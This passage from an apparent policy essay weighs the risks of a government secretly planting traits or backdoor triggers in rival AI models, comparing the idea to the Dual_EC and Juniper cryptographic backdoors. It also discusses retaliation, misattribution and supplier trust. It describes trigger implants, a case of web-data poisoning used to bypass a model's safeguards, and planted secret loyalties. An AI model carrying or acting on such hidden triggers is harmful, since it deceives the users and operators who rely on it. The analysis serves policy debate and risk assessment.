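d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can reconstruct sQ from the output by trying the missing digits, then multiply it by d to get the generator's next secret state. They can then predict all the numbers the generator produces from that point on, and the encryption keys made from them. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had designed Dual_EC to allow this.

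Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had put Dual_EC into some of its firewalls with a Q of its own. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, which would let anyone who knew the matching d read traffic that the firewalls had encrypted. The intruder only had to change one constant in the existing code, not design a back door.

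An implanted trigger would in one respect be even easier to take over than Dual_EC, which only someone who knows d can exploit. Anyone who finds a model's trigger can use it, and in Sumit and colleagues' tests some student models also responded to strings that were not the trigger. Juniper could at least send its customers a corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish one too, but can't make people delete the old copies or the products they built from them.

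The comparison is also weaker because Dual_EC was a general tool for reading encrypted traffic, whereas many traits would be useful only to the sender. A criminal, for example, would gain little from a model's slight preference for one country. The danger of takeover is greatest for triggered behaviour, which would also give the sender the most control.

### Retaliation

In September, China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures, but only if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies. It used the word "countermeasures" in a political sense and didn't say what they would be. The advisory it was responding to had already recommended altered answers, which suggests that the ministry didn't consider the advice alone reason enough to retaliate. It would have a much stronger reason if it discovered a trait planted on a US agency's orders.

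China could also retaliate in kind, and more easily. A Chinese developer that releases open weights can train a trait into them directly, while an American provider that only supplies answers can't. American companies that build on Chinese weights are therefore more exposed to a deliberate trait than Chinese companies are to one hidden in American answers.

American policy writers already treat implanting traits in a rival's model as a hostile act when China is the suspect. Mahmood classes poisoning training data as sabotage, and he warns that Chinese operatives could give an American model a secret loyalty that would remain when the military used it. If Washington had done something similar first, it would have more trouble persuading other governments that China's actions were unacceptable.

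Mistaken blame is another risk. Mahmood describes a 2025 case in which one Western researcher planted a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's R1 by changing text on the open web that he guessed developers would train on. The trigger let him bypass the model's safeguards. If one person can do this at almost no cost, Beijing could easily mistake a hobbyist's experiment for a US operation, especially if US officials had been hinting at one. Under the 2015 norms, states should consider the difficulty of attribution before they respond to an incident, but a government under domestic pressure might not wait to do so.

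### Trust in exported models

Many companies train their own systems on a provider's answers with permission. If they learned that the provider had secretly shaped a rival's model, they would have to wonder whether the answers they received were altered too, and they would have less reason to trust its assurances.

An American court has accepted that a provider's control over its own model can be a security risk. The case began when Anthropic refused contract terms allowing the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September 2026.

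The dispute was over a statute that defines a supply-chain risk partly by the possibility that someone may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this requires ill intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean simply to arrange, operate or control skilfully. The majority held that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

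The law is unsettled. A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite conclusion on a parallel designation under a different statute, and described the government's record as "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November.

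The ruling concerned restrictions that Anthropic had stated openly, not distillation. But if control without bad motives can make a supplier a risk, a supplier that secretly planted a trait in someone else's model would be much easier to classify as one. A foreign government could cite the American court's reasoning to exclude American models from its own systems.

Foreign customers have other reasons for caution. In June, Masnick (2026) reported that Anthropic had shut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government imposed export controls on them. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington wants global access to American AI to stay aligned with its own interests. Customers notice a cutoff at once and can prepare for one by keeping a second supplier. A hidden trait would be much harder to prepare for, particularly if the second supplier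 had trained on the first one's answers.

Past scandals suggest that the commercial damage might be limited. The Carnegie Endowment lists cases in which governments or companies weakened encryption standards, inserted back doors or built undisclosed functions into products, and finds that these have not fundamentally changed the world's reliance on such technology. Buyers in those cases often had few alternatives, but buyers of AI models can download capable open-weight models and run them on their own computers. Many of those models are Chinese, so an American implant might drive customers from American providers to the models it was meant to undermine.
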